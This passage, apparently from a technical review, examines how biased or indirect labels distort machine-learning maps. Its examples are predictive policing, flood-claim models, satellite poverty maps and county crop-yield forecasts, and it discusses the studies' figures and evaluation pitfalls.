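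The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two conditions. In the boxes, officers made about twice as many arrests on algorithm days. These boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were lower in one division (8.5% versus 14.9%) and not significantly different in the other two.

The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigated PredPol, notes that the company's founders ran this study. The trial compared the algorithm's maps with those of analysts from the same police force, so it would not reveal a bias common to both, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether the arrests as a whole were biased. The trial also did not test the feedback loop, because the algorithm learned from reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, not from arrests. In a system that used arrests as labels, the additional arrests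 would have entered the training data.

Patrols can also prevent crime, which the urn model ignores. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*) ran a year-long experiment in Pittsburgh in which the two halves of each police zone alternated weekly in receiving extra patrols at predicted hot spots. Serious violent crime was 25.3% lower in these hot spots, which had about 13 patrols a week, than in the control hot spots, which had about 2. The researchers found no evidence that the patrols led to excessive arrests of minorities. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reports that the experiment's 20,000 patrols led to four arrests. Patrols like these would add almost nothing to the records, and by preventing crimes they would make a hot spot look safer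 in the next training data than it would be without them.

Other places may differ. Akpinar and colleagues note that a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a fall in crime. The Markup examined arrest records from 11 jurisdictions and found that the arrest rate in predicted areas was the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime there for that period. In contrast, Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) used features of one large US jurisdiction's patrol policy to isolate the effect of police presence caused by an algorithm. Jabri found that this presence reduced serious crime but had racially disproportionate effects on arrests for serious violent crimes and in traffic incidents. Traffic arrests depend heavily on whether an officer is there to see the offence, so using them as labels could contribute to the feedback loop.

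### Labels from victims' reports

Feedback from patrols affects data on reported crimes much less, but victims report at different rates in different places. Akpinar and colleagues studied the effect of these differences without any patrols. They used a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, which asked whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. Depending on the district, 13 to 33% of victims had reported the crime.

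The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched each district's population and victimisation rate, then deleted crimes at random to match the district's reporting rate. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on the remaining crimes and had it choose 50 hot spots a day from a grid of one-kilometre cells. In Usaquén, the district with the highest victimisation rate (18%) and the lowest reporting rate (13%), the model placed 20.4% of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where victims reported 28% of crimes, it placed 126.1% of the true number. A model trained on all the simulated crimes chose about the right number in every district.

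A moving average of past crimes in each cell produced similar errors, so the distortion came from the records rather than one particular algorithm. The reporting rate is P(recorded|Y=1) in the recording formula. A cell in Usaquén must have more than twice as many crimes as one in Kennedy to produce the same number of records.

Since the researchers knew these rates, they could divide each prediction by its district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth but often selected the wrong cells. Deleting most crimes at random leaves a noisy pattern inside each district, and scaling every cell in a district by the same factor does not remove that noise. A real police force would also have to estimate the reporting rates, and few cities have surveys detailed enough for this.

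The direction of the distortion can also vary. US studies that Akpinar and colleagues review do not find that poorer neighbourhoods consistently report less. In one of them, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25 to 33% for other racial combinations. Using reported crime to allocate patrols can therefore send too many to some disadvantaged areas and too few to others.

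*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared the PredPol algorithm with traditional hot-spot maps, which show the density of past crimes, in a simulation of Baltimore. The simulation replayed 300 days of recorded crime with 40 or 400 officers, who each had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the neighbourhood they patrolled. In four of the eight scenarios, the police also learned of crimes from victims' reports.

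Patrols became more concentrated over time under both methods. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in average police presence in five. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol amplified bias faster and might do worse in the long run. In most scenarios, however, the racial gap changed fastest under a hot-spot map of the last month's crimes. In some scenarios, unlike in Oakland, the bias led to more patrols in white neighbourhoods.

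These results provide little evidence about uneven reporting, because the simulation treated recorded crimes as the true crimes and gave each one the same 40% chance of being reported, wherever it happened. The results mainly show that replacing the algorithm with a simple crime map does not remove the feedback.

Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026), in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, look for suspicious records directly. They used 1.8 million crime records from Mexico City to compute an embedding for each of 1,058 map cells. Each embedding is a list of numbers that summarises the types of crime recorded in the cell and when they enter the records. The researchers then flagged cells whose records differ from those of the cells with the most similar embeddings. A flag may mean under-reporting, but it may also reflect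 unusual land use or a real difference in crime, and the researchers state that it is impossible to tell which from the records alone. The method would also miss under-reporting shared by similar cells.

### Flood damage and insurance claims

Flood records need no patrols, but they do require something for the water to damage. A flooded field usually leaves no insurance claim. For a claim, the water has to damage a building, the building must have a policy and the owner must file:

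P(claim) = P(flood) × P(damaged building | flood) × P(policy | damaged building) × P(owner files | policy and damage)

Flood researchers call the first factor the hazard, and they call the people and property in the water's path the exposure. A damage report does not require an insurance policy, but someone still has to notice and report the damage, as with street floods in New York's 311 data.

Mobley, Sebastian and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of continuous flood hazard using random forest classification*, trained a random forest on 184,826 claims to the US National Flood Insurance Program from southeast Texas between 1976 and 2017. This type of model combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs included elevation, distance to streams and to the coast, height above the nearest stream, the share of sealed ground, surface roughness and how quickly the soil absorbs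 water. The researchers dropped two other inputs, a terrain wetness index and the upstream area that drains into a cell, because they contributed least.

Claims identify buildings that floods damaged but not those they left undamaged, so for each claim the researchers drew a random building from the same watershed and year as a comparison. Because both groups consist of buildings, the model cannot score well merely by recognising built-up land. This method does not address differences in insurance, since an uninsured house that flooded can enter the comparison group as if it had stayed dry.

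Suppose 200 of 1,000 houses flood in each of two neighbourhoods, and 60% of the flooded houses are insured in the first but only 15% in the second. If all the insured owners file claims, the register will contain 120 claims from the first neighbourhood and 30 from the second. A model trained on these claims will predict four times as much flood risk in the first neighbourhood if any of its inputs distinguish the two.

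In Texas, the model had an AUROC of 0.895 on a random 30% of the data. When the researchers held out one year at a time, the average was 0.884, with lows of 0.730 for the year of Hurricane Ike and 0.761 for the year of Hurricane Harvey. They did not hold out whole areas, so a test house could stand next to a training house that had flooded in the same storm or in another year. Every split used claims as labels, so differences in insurance uptake would have raised these scores.

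The study's main result is that 649,000 buildings have at least a 1% chance of flooding each year, about three times as many as in the official high-risk zones. This number depends on how the researchers built the training data. They treated the model's output p as the probability of flooding at least once in 42 years and converted it to an annual chance with 1 − (1 − p)^(1/42), so the total includes every building with an output above 0.34. However, half of the training examples were claims, while the region had at most about one claim for every ten buildings over the whole period. Training on such a balanced sample makes the outputs higher than the real frequency of claims. Missing insurance has the opposite effect, because floods at uninsured buildings produce no claims. The size of either error is unknown without reference data on actual flooding.

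Collins, Sanchez and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting flood damage probability across the conterminous United States*, used 71,434 damage reports from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. They trained separate random forests for large watersheds and reached an average AUROC of 0.75. Distance to a stream, elevation and extreme rainfall were among the strongest predictors, as one would expect if the models had learned the hazard. Predicted damage probabilities also tended to be highest where urban roads were dense. Roads and other sealed surfaces increase runoff, but places with many of them also have more property to damage and more people to report it.

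Insurance uptake creates a similar ambiguity. Rules in official flood zones can require owners to buy insurance, and these zones are mostly low and close to water. Elevation and distance to a stream clearly influence flooding, but they could also predict claims partly because they predict the number of policies.

These results make it plausible, but do not demonstrate, that the models' predictions partly reflect exposure or insurance instead of hazard. The Texas study did not compare its predictions with independent maps of flooding or check whether its errors varied with the share of insured buildings. The national model's score measures agreement with damage reports, so it cannot distinguish hazard from exposure or insurance either.

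Collins and colleagues set out to predict damage, so they included measures of socio-economic exposure among their inputs. Predicted damage can be the right target for an insurer estimating how many claims to expect or an agency planning disaster aid, just as the intervention index suited South Tyrol's road service. But a planner deciding whether to allow houses on an empty field needs to know the hazard, and claims provide no direct evidence about that field because it has had no buildings to insure.

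## Official wealth measures and the urban-rural divide

Household wealth surveys include remote villages because a statistics office draws a sample of places and sends interviewers there. Records that depend on someone filing a report often miss remote landslides and uninsured houses. But towns are usually richer than the countryside, so a model trained on wealth surveys can score well by telling the two apart. The labels also depend on which possessions the office counts as wealth and how accurately it publishes household locations.

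### From a survey to a map

Many poverty maps take their labels from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme that has run more than 400 surveys in over 90 low- and middle-income countries since 1984. According to Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poverty Mapping*, an annual survey in one country typically costs 1.5 to 2 million US dollars, which is one reason to fill the gaps between surveyed places with satellite data. Interviewers visit clusters of households, each roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood, and record possessions, such as a radio, and housing features, such as a cement floor. Statisticians combine the answers into a wealth index for each household, and mapmakers average it over the cluster.

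Sarmadi, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Explaining Satellite Based Poverty Predictions with Convolutional Neural Networks*, took a neural network that could already recognise objects in photographs and trained it to predict a place's brightness at night from a daytime satellite image. This training needs no survey, because satellites measure night lights everywhere. The researchers then used the 1,280 numbers in the network's last layer before the output to describe each image.

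Finally, a regression links these numbers to the wealth index at the surveyed places. Let w_i be the wealth of place i and x_i its image features. Ridge regression chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σ (w_i − β₀ − β·x_i)² + λ‖β‖²

The first term penalises errors. The second penalises large coefficients, which keeps a model with many features from fitting the noise in a few hundred surveyed places. The fitted equation then predicts wealth wherever an image exists.

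At 608 survey sites in Tanzania, the best version's predictions explained 67% of the variation in the wealth index (R² = 0.67). It also sorted the sites into wealth groups better than 102 development researchers who looked at sharper images. Developers typically validate such maps by R², as the World Bank notes on its development blog.

### Ten countries, inside and outside towns

A map with a high national score may still fail to distinguish rich from poor places within towns or within the countryside. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested this in ten countries. They used DHS wealth indices for seven, an asset index for Mexico, household income for the United States and estimated consumption for India. They classified regions as urban or rural using each dataset's own definition.

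The researchers extracted image features using random convolutional features, a method that passes fixed random filters over an image and records the responses. These features were not tuned to wealth or night lights. The researchers averaged them over up to 100 image tiles per region. They then trained a ridge regression on a random 75% of regions and tested it on the rest, repeating this 100 times per country.

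They measured success by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 for whole countries, but from 0.51 to 0.74 within urban areas and 0.40 to 0.82 within rural ones. In every country, the urban or rural correlation, or both, was more than 0.09 below the national figure. Rural areas were harder to rank in Colombia, Peru and the United States, and urban areas were harder in the other seven countries.

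This drop alone is weak evidence that a model relies on settlement type, because wealth varies less within towns than across a country. Suppose half of all places are urban, with an average wealth of 1, and half are rural, with an average of −1, and wealth has a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Predictions that equal true wealth plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 use no shortcut, yet their ordinary (Pearson) correlation with true wealth is √(2/3) ≈ 0.82 nationally and only √(1/2) ≈ 0.71 within each group. Predictions that only separate town from country would reach 0.71 nationally but could not rank places within either group. The real models had some ability to rank places within both groups, so they had learned more than settlement type.

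In a second, more informative comparison, Aiken and colleagues trained a model on the same features to predict whether a region is urban, then used its output as a wealth prediction. The table compares this model and the wealth model by their rank correlation with true wealth. The last column comes from a simulated aid programme for the poorest 20% of regions. It gives the change, in percentage points, in the rural share of the selected regions when the programme uses satellite predictions instead of survey data.

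| Country | Predicted wealth | Predicted urban status | Change in rural share of aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 0.83 | 0.70 | −4.2 |
| Honduras | 0.82 | 0.75 | −3.5 |
| India | 0.74 | 0.26 | −0.7 |
| Indonesia | 0.78 | 0.71 | −1.3 |
| Kenya | 0.77 | 0.55 | −3.3 |
| Mexico | 0.83 | 0.57 | −1.7 |
| Nigeria | 0.83 | 0.72 | −2.4 |
| Peru | 0.83 | 0.74 | −4.9 |
| Philippines | 0.72 | 0.63 | +3.3 |
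| United States | 0.71 | 0.24 | +2.1 |

In Honduras and Indonesia, a model that predicts wealth only from how urban a place looks does almost as well as the wealth model. In India and the United States it does poorly, so the wealth models there must use much other information. Aiken and colleagues also found that national scores tended to be higher where wealth and urban status were more closely correlated.

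They conclude that in many countries, much of the national accuracy seems to come from distinguishing urban from rural areas. They inferred this from scores and did not alter the images, for example by removing buildings, to see whether the predictions would change. Evidence on what other models use is mixed. In the studies that Sarmadi and colleagues review, one model relied most on distance to the nearest urban area and on night lights, and another on the number of trucks. Which inputs mattered most depended partly on which ones the researchers had supplied.

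### Effects on aid, and two recalibrations

The simulated national programme targeted poor regions fairly well, with 54 to 71% of the regions it selected truly among the poorest fifth. The figure was 38 to 73% when the programme covered only rural regions and 46 to 65% when it covered only urban ones.

In eight countries, rural regions received less aid when it was allocated using satellite predictions instead of survey data. One cause is shrinkage toward the mean. Regression predictions vary less than true wealth, so the poorest places look less poor than they are. For comparison, Aiken and colleagues added random noise to the true wealth values until the mean squared error matched that of the satellite predictions. In the Philippines and the United States, the noise shifted aid away from rural regions, while the satellite predictions shifted it toward them.

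Ordinary noise therefore cannot explain the result in these two countries. The researchers suggest that the models associate built-up land with wealth and miss poor urban areas. In the United States, more aid tended to go to rural regions in runs where predicted wealth followed predicted urban status more closely (a correlation of 0.47). The correlation was 0.19 in the Philippines and between −0.11 and 0.12 elsewhere. This is the study's best evidence of a harmful shortcut, though the shift in aid was only two to three percentage points.

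Aiken and colleagues tried two corrections:

- Mean recalibration adds one constant to all urban predictions and another to all rural ones, so that the average prediction in each group matches the training data.
- Threshold recalibration sets separate cut-offs for urban and rural regions, so that each group receives the share of aid it would have received in the training data.

Mean recalibration often brought aid closer to the survey-based allocation and raised R² by up to 0.02. It also increased the rural share everywhere, which worsened the existing error in the Philippines and the United States and introduced an error in Mexico. Threshold recalibration brought the allocation close to the correct one in all ten countries. This is unsurprising, because the random splits gave the training and test sets similar wealth distributions.

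Both methods require urban or rural labels for every region on the map. When the researchers used satellite predictions of urban status instead, neither method helped much. Neither method can improve the ranking within a group, because adding the same constant to every town or moving the cut-off for all of them leaves their order unchanged.

### When settlement type is real evidence

Urban regions were richer on average than rural ones in all ten countries. The absence of buildings and paved roads is therefore evidence of poverty for an agency looking for the poorest places in a whole country. A national map that relies on this evidence can be right for a good reason and, judging by the 54 to 71% success rate, it often is. The same reliance becomes a shortcut if a city government uses the map to decide which neighbourhoods need help.

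The strength of this defence depends on whether towns are really as rich as the labels indicate. Wealth indices often place almost no one in a large city among a country's poor. In *The polychoric dual-component wealth index as an alternative to the DHS index*, Martel, Mbofana and Cousens (2021) reject the explanation that even the poorest city dwellers in these countries are generally better off than most rural people. They attribute most of the pattern to the way statisticians construct the index.

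### Which possessions count as wealth

The standard index uses principal component analysis, a method for summarising many correlated variables. It gives each possession a weight v_k and adds up

score = Σ v_k a_k

where a_k is the household's standardised value for possession k. The method chooses the weights so that the scores vary as much as possible between households, with the sum of the squared weights fixed at 1. Nothing in this calculation refers to money. It yields a measure of wealth only if the strongest pattern in what households own together reflects wealth.

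Electricity, televisions and refrigerators tend to occur together, mostly in towns, so they get large weights in the wealth index. In a 2008 survey of Mozambique, Martel and colleagues found weights of 0.273 for electricity and 0.271 for a television, but −0.006 for goats, −0.011 for pigs, −0.025 for chickens and −0.058 for a bicycle. A farmer who bought a bicycle or more goats would therefore get a lower wealth score. The index placed 96% of people in the capital, Maputo, in the richest fifth of the country and none in the poorest three fifths.

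Martel and colleagues' three main changes were to order categories such as floor materials from cheap to expensive, use a correlation measure suited to ordered categories, and add the second principal component, which mostly reflected rural wealth such as livestock. The share of Maputo's people in the richest fifth fell to 67%, and 13% were now in the poorest three fifths. This was much closer to the pattern in a 2008/2009 household budget survey.

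In 2011, the DHS wealth index put 99% of people in Ethiopia's capital, Addis Ababa, in the richest fifth, even though the DHS had already revised its method to reduce urban bias. The alternative index put 84% in that group, and a household expenditure survey put 64% there.

These comparisons cover whole populations because the researchers had no dataset with both the possessions and the spending of the same households. Spending also differs from wealth. A review that Martel and colleagues cite calls asset indices "valid but distinct" and notes that possessions acquired over years may reflect long-term circumstances better than current spending, which can fluctuate. Negative weights for livestock are harder to defend on these grounds.

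If a wealth index favours urban goods, a satellite model tested against it scores better by treating towns as rich. Some of the model's errors about poor city dwellers would then not lower its score, because the labels contain the same errors. Tennant, Ru and colleagues, in *Microlevel structural poverty estimates for southern and eastern Africa*, note that satellite methods have predicted asset indices better than consumption-based poverty. Shared errors would fit this result, but consumption would also be harder to predict from buildings and roads because it fluctuates. Martel and colleagues did not train satellite models on either index, so the effect on maps is plausible but not demonstrated.

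### Assets and consumption in Sri Lanka

*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) compares an asset index with official estimates of consumption poverty in 331 Sri Lankan districts. Ranking the districts by the index, which was computed from the 2012 census, identified only 17 of the 25 that were poorest according to the official estimates. Those estimates also used the 2012 census, which probably makes the two measures agree more than independent ones would.

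The researchers then predicted the index for 13,985 Grama Niladhari divisions, the country's smallest administrative units. Their random forest used mobile phone records, satellite and map data, and image embeddings. They trained it to identify divisions with an index below −3, then used its output to rank all divisions by predicted poverty.

In tests that held out whole districts, the quarter of divisions that the model predicted to be poorest contained 83.0% of the poorest quarter according to the index. Choosing the divisions that were darkest at night found 45.0%, and a random choice would find 25%. The model's recall was 0.829 with held-out districts and 0.870 under random splits. In tests that held out one province at a time, recall ranged from 0.461 in the Northern Province to 0.944 in the Western Province.

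Even the district-level score may be too high. Algama and colleagues could not establish whether the network that produced the image embeddings had been trained on labels from the held-out districts. The score also measures agreement with the asset index, and they did not test the model directly against consumption.

All 1,925 divisions below the −3 cut-off were rural, so the model had no examples of urban poverty to learn from. In the training data, any input that identified a town was a perfect sign that the place was not poor, and one of the inputs was a map of urban areas. The model's rank correlation with the index was 0.756 within rural areas and 0.516 within urban ones. The researchers note that the index varies less within towns, which could also lower the urban correlation, and that the comparison does not identify the cause of the gap.

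They also measured how much each division differs from its surroundings, using the gap between its index and the average of its eight nearest neighbours. Average error was 10.8% higher in the third of divisions with the largest gaps than in the third with the smallest. Across all divisions, gap size and error were weakly associated, with a rank correlation of 0.079. These results include rich enclaves as well as poor ones.

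The association between gap and error was somewhat stronger for models that used only satellite and map data (0.178) than for those that used only phone records (0.134), but the researchers did not test whether this difference was larger than chance would produce. Satellite and map data may vary too smoothly to show local contrasts. Adding inputs that described how each division's satellite data differed from its neighbours' raised recall by only 0.17 percentage points. The building-damage models that relied on a building's surroundings had a similar weakness, but in that case an experiment had identified the cause.

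### Displaced survey coordinates

To protect the people it interviews, the DHS moves each cluster's published location in a random direction. *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (Pettersson and Daoud, 2025) reports that the distance is uniformly random, up to 2 km for urban clusters and up to 5 km for rural ones, except that for 1% of rural clusters it can reach 10 km.

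*Modeling Urban/Rural Fractions in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2022) describes each place using satellite data from within 500 m of the published point. Under the rules for displacing these points, only about 25% of urban clusters and 10% of rural ones have their true centre inside that circle. The image and the label can therefore belong to different kinds of places. The paper gives the example of an urban cluster in Blantyre, Malawi, whose published location lies in the mountains.

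Most displacements in a large city leave the point within the city, so the wider setting still matches the label even if the streets and roofs in the image do not. Displacement thus makes local signs of wealth noisier than settlement type, and algorithms tend to rely on the less noisy feature. This is a plausible reason for models to use the urban-rural contrast, but testing it would require comparing models trained on true and displaced coordinates. A wider image window is more likely to include the true location. Aiken and colleagues used areas with a radius of 2 to 5 km for this reason, but averaging over such an area also blurs differences between neighbourhoods.

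Pettersson and Daoud tried to correct for displacement by assigning each wealth label to every known settlement where the cluster might really have been. If y_j is the wealth of cluster j, f(x_i) the prediction for settlement i and P_ji the probability that the cluster was there, the model minimises the average over clusters of

Σ_i P_ji (f(x_i) − y_j)²

Correcting for the displaced labels made the predictions worse. Across 37 surveys from 25 African countries, R² was 0.465 with the correction and 0.546 with the published coordinates. The researchers suspect the problem was their list of settlements, which is incomplete and probably favours larger and more accessible places. The probabilities they assigned to settlements also ignored population, although surveys are more likely to sample populous settlements.

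Another version kept the published point and linked it to nearby settlements. It reached 0.569, but this gain is smaller than the standard deviation across test folds (0.047).

### Representing poverty beyond urbanisation

Mapping a single city removes most of the urban-rural contrast. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) mapped Phnom Penh, Dhaka and Cape Town individually in *Learning Multidimensional Urban Poverty Representation with Satellite Imagery*. They trained one image network to predict a place's distance from hospitals, schools, town halls and banks, a second to predict the average floor area of its buildings, and a third to predict its brightness at night. Bright industrial zones can make a poor district look prosperous, so for the third network they replaced the image patches that the building network relied on least with averages of neighbouring patches.

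| City | R², night lights alone | R², combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Phnom Penh | 0.435 | 0.489 |
| Dhaka | 0.297 | 0.324 |
| Cape Town | 0.589 | 0.608 |

The improvements are modest. Replacing the patches accounted for only 0.009 of the R² in Phnom Penh. The combined model also did better when trained on one city and tested on another, with an average correlation of 0.384, compared with 0.318 for night lights alone.

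Park and colleagues predicted the number of poor residents in each district, which they calculated by multiplying its population by its poverty rate. A model can therefore use population as another proxy, gaining accuracy by recognising populous districts even if it cannot tell which have higher poverty rates.

Another approach is to predict the components of poverty separately. *Mapping the dimensions of poverty through big data* (2025) does this for ten kinds of deprivation in Cambodia, including poor sanitation and a lack of electricity. Night lights are still among the key predictors. They are close to direct evidence of electricity access but only a proxy for a target such as food consumption. Separate maps at least let users judge the link between night lights and each deprivation.

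Individual predictions remain uncertain even when the overall score is good. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) attaches a range to each prediction and finds that large errors in the underlying model make these ranges wide. A village slightly below the poverty line could easily appear above it and lose access to aid.

In *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026) found that models in East Africa overestimate welfare in poor and rural areas and in economies that depend on a single sector, and underestimate it in wealthier, urban and more diversified ones. Aiken and colleagues found the same urban-rural direction of error in their ten countries. Shrinkage toward the mean also produces this pattern, so it is not evidence that a model assigns too much wealth to towns. Ru and colleagues also tried models that account for location and let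 relationships vary between places. These improved accuracy overall, but only marginally in the areas where predictions had been worst.

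## Regional statistics and persistent differences between regions

Household surveys describe single villages and neighbourhoods, but official statistics on harvests or economic output usually give one figure a year for a whole county or district. A model trained on county crop yields learns from that figure as if it described every field in the county. A county's yield is usually close to the previous year's because soils, climate and farming methods change slowly. A model can therefore score well by learning which counties usually have high yields, even if it cannot tell a good year from a bad one.

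### Variance between and within regions

Let y_rt be the yield of region r in year t, ȳ_r the region's average over all years, and ȳ the average over all regions and years. If every region has a figure for every year, the variance of the labels splits exactly into two parts:

mean of (y_rt − ȳ)² = mean of (ȳ_r − ȳ)² + mean of (y_rt − ȳ_r)²

The first part is the variance between regions, and the second is the variance within regions over time. R² compares a model's squared errors with the total variance:

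R² = 1 − Σ(y_rt − ŷ_rt)² / Σ(y_rt − ȳ)²

where ŷ_rt is the prediction. Suppose the variance is 4 between regions and 1 within them, in squared tonnes per hectare. A predictor that knows only each region's average makes no error on the first part and misses all of the second, so its R² is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If a drought cuts yields by two tonnes, it predicts the same harvest as in any other year.

In practice, the average has to be estimated from earlier years. If there are ten such years and the yearly fluctuations are independent, the error variance rises from 1 to 1.1 and R² falls only to 0.78.

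A single pooled score also cannot show which part of the variation a model predicts well. One model might predict every regional average exactly but explain only a quarter of the yearly variation, which leaves an error variance of 0.75 and an R² of 0.85. Another might predict every yearly fluctuation exactly but get the regional averages wrong by enough to have the same error variance and R². Only the second model would be much use for warning of a bad harvest.

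Whether relying on regional averages is a shortcut depends on the use, as with the urban-rural contrast in poverty maps. It is a shortcut for an agency that wants early warning of crop failure, but not for one deciding where to build grain stores.

### A global benchmark of yield forecasts

Kallenberg, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the State of AI for Crop Yield Forecasting*, scored these abilities separately. They used 63 single-country datasets, 36 for maize and 27 for wheat, covering more than 12,000 administrative regions. The inputs described weather, soil moisture, vegetation and soils. For each of the last five available years, the researchers trained the models on all earlier years and forecast that year's harvest.

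They included two simple baselines that use no weather data. "Average" predicts a region's mean yield over the training years. "Trend" extends a straight line fitted to the region's recent yields if they show a significant trend, and otherwise predicts the mean.

The researchers measured four kinds of skill:

- Overall skill compares predicted and observed yields across all regions and test years, using R² and a normalised error (NRMSE).
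- Spatial skill is the correlation between predicted and observed yields across regions within one year. The score is the median over the test years.
- Temporal skill is the correlation across years within one region. The score is the median over regions.
- Anomaly skill is the correlation over all regions and years after subtracting each region's observed average from both the predictions and the observations.

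For each type of model, the table gives medians across countries for the one with the lowest median error. LPJmL simulates crop growth from physical and biological equations. TabICL and TabDPT are tabular foundation models pretrained on other data tables. The Transformer and TST are neural networks that take daily weather and satellite series as input.

| Crop | Model | NRMSE | R² | Spatial | Temporal | Anomaly |
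|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | Trend | 25.4 | 0.18 | 0.71 | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Maize | LPJmL | 34.1 | −0.31 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Maize | Random forest | 24.8 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Maize | TabICL | 24.2 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Maize | Transformer | 23.0 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Wheat | Trend | 18.3 | 0.03 | 0.73 | −0.46 | −0.18 |
| Wheat | LPJmL | 23.5 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
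| Wheat | XGBoost | 16.7 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Wheat | TabDPT | 15.9 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Wheat | TST | 19.5 | 0.25 | 0.77 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Every type of model had much more spatial than temporal skill. For maize, the Trend baseline ranked regions about as well as the best models, even though it used no information about the season. For wheat, it had a smaller overall error than LPJmL (18.3 against 23.5), although LPJmL had the highest temporal skill and Trend the lowest. A developer who chose between these two by overall error would pick Trend, which is worse at telling good years from bad.

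Trend's R² is far below the 0.8 of the worked example, despite its high spatial correlation. Errors in the general level of yields, such as those that arise when yields are unusually low across a whole country, reduce R² but don't affect the correlation.

The negative temporal scores result partly from the test design. Each forecast uses data from the earlier test years, so a good harvest tends to raise the forecasts after it. Over only five years, this pushes the correlation below zero even if yields fluctuate at random.

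For both crops, all three types of data-driven model in the table scored significantly higher than the Trend baseline on both measures of yearly variation, the temporal and anomaly scores, although TST's scores were still about zero. The best data-driven model had a smaller overall error than the best of Average, Trend and LPJmL in 26 of 36 countries for maize and 21 of 27 for wheat. The median reductions were 8.8% for maize and 11.9% for wheat. This comparison uses the lowest test error on each side, which may favour the data-driven models because there were more of them to choose from.

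Persistent regional differences account for much of the pooled accuracy in the benchmark, but this does not show that the models make no use of weather. Kallenberg and colleagues also made forecasts with data from only the first half of the season. Adding the second half raised median temporal skill by 0.12 for TabICL on maize and by 0.13 for TabDPT on wheat, but raised their spatial skill by only 0.02 to 0.03, so these models evidently use information about the current season. Their yearly predictions may still be weak because the data leave out fertiliser, irrigation, crop varieties and pests.

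The anomaly score subtracts the observed regional average from both the observations and the predictions. A model that is always one tonne too high in some regions therefore scores lower, even if it predicts every rise and fall correctly.

### The 2012 drought

Another way to test whether a model can predict the effect of weather on yields is to look at a single extreme year. In *Evaluating and improving crop-yield forecasting methods during extreme drought*, Gupta, Ming and Mohler (2026) predicted county corn yields in the US Corn Belt for 2012, when a severe drought cut the national yield by about 13%. Their inputs were 16 weather variables and each county's past yields.

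A linear model (Lasso) trained on 80% of the 2012 data reached an R² of 0.79 on the remaining 20%. When trained on data from 1980 to 2011 instead, it reached only 0.41 for 2012. The higher score required no forecasting, because the training data included the drought's effects on neighbouring counties.

The best model, a neural network called VITA, reached an R² of 0.56 in the drought year when trained on earlier years. In the normal year 2013, VITA reached 0.58 and the linear model 0.40, so neither did clearly worse in the drought. This is consistent with the models having learned useful relationships between weather and yield, but an R² computed within one year measures how well a model separates counties, and VITA also received each county's five previous yields. Gupta and colleagues did not report results for a model using past yields alone, which would show how much the weather data added.

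### How the validation scheme changes the score

Repeated labels also affect what a held-out test measures. *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2026) predicted US county crop yields using embeddings from AlphaEarth, a Google DeepMind model that summarises a year of satellite and other data in 64 numbers for each 10-metre pixel. The study averaged these numbers over each county's cropland and compared them with conventional inputs, such as vegetation indices, rainfall and temperature. The labels were US Department of Agriculture yields for 2017 to 2024. The 6,325 corn records cover about 790 counties a year, so most counties appear several times.

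The table shows R² for random forests under four schemes. East and West are two ecological regions of the Corn Belt.

| Test | Corn, embeddings | Corn, conventional | Soybean, embeddings | Soybean, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out state-years | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Held-out years | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Trained in West, tested in East | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Trained in East, tested in West | 0.02 | 0.66 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

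In the first scheme, a test might hold out Iowa in 2019 but leave Iowa's other years in the training data. A model that can identify a county from its inputs could then predict the county's usual yield. Holding out a whole year has the same weakness, but holding out an entire ecological region does not. When the researchers held out whole regions, the embeddings' score for corn in the West fell to almost zero. When models trained in the United States were tested in Argentina, the embeddings' R² for soybeans was −2.13, much worse than predicting the Argentine average everywhere, while the conventional inputs reached 0.27.

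The conventional inputs still predicted western yields fairly well, so the difficulty of predicting those yields cannot alone explain why the embeddings failed there. Ma and colleagues found that the embeddings of the two regions hardly overlapped, so the model may have learned relationships that hold only in one of them. They suggest that AlphaEarth's training on terrain and on Wikipedia articles about places made the embeddings specific to location. The results would also fit a model that had memorized county averages, but the published scores combine differences between counties with changes over time, so they cannot be used to separate the two explanations.

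Changing how data are split into training and test sets can alter more than the distance between training and test locations. *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping* (2026) found higher scores when the test blocks were in the same county as the training blocks than when a whole county was held out. It warns against comparing these scores directly because the two evaluations also covered different sets of crop classes.

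### Leakage between official series

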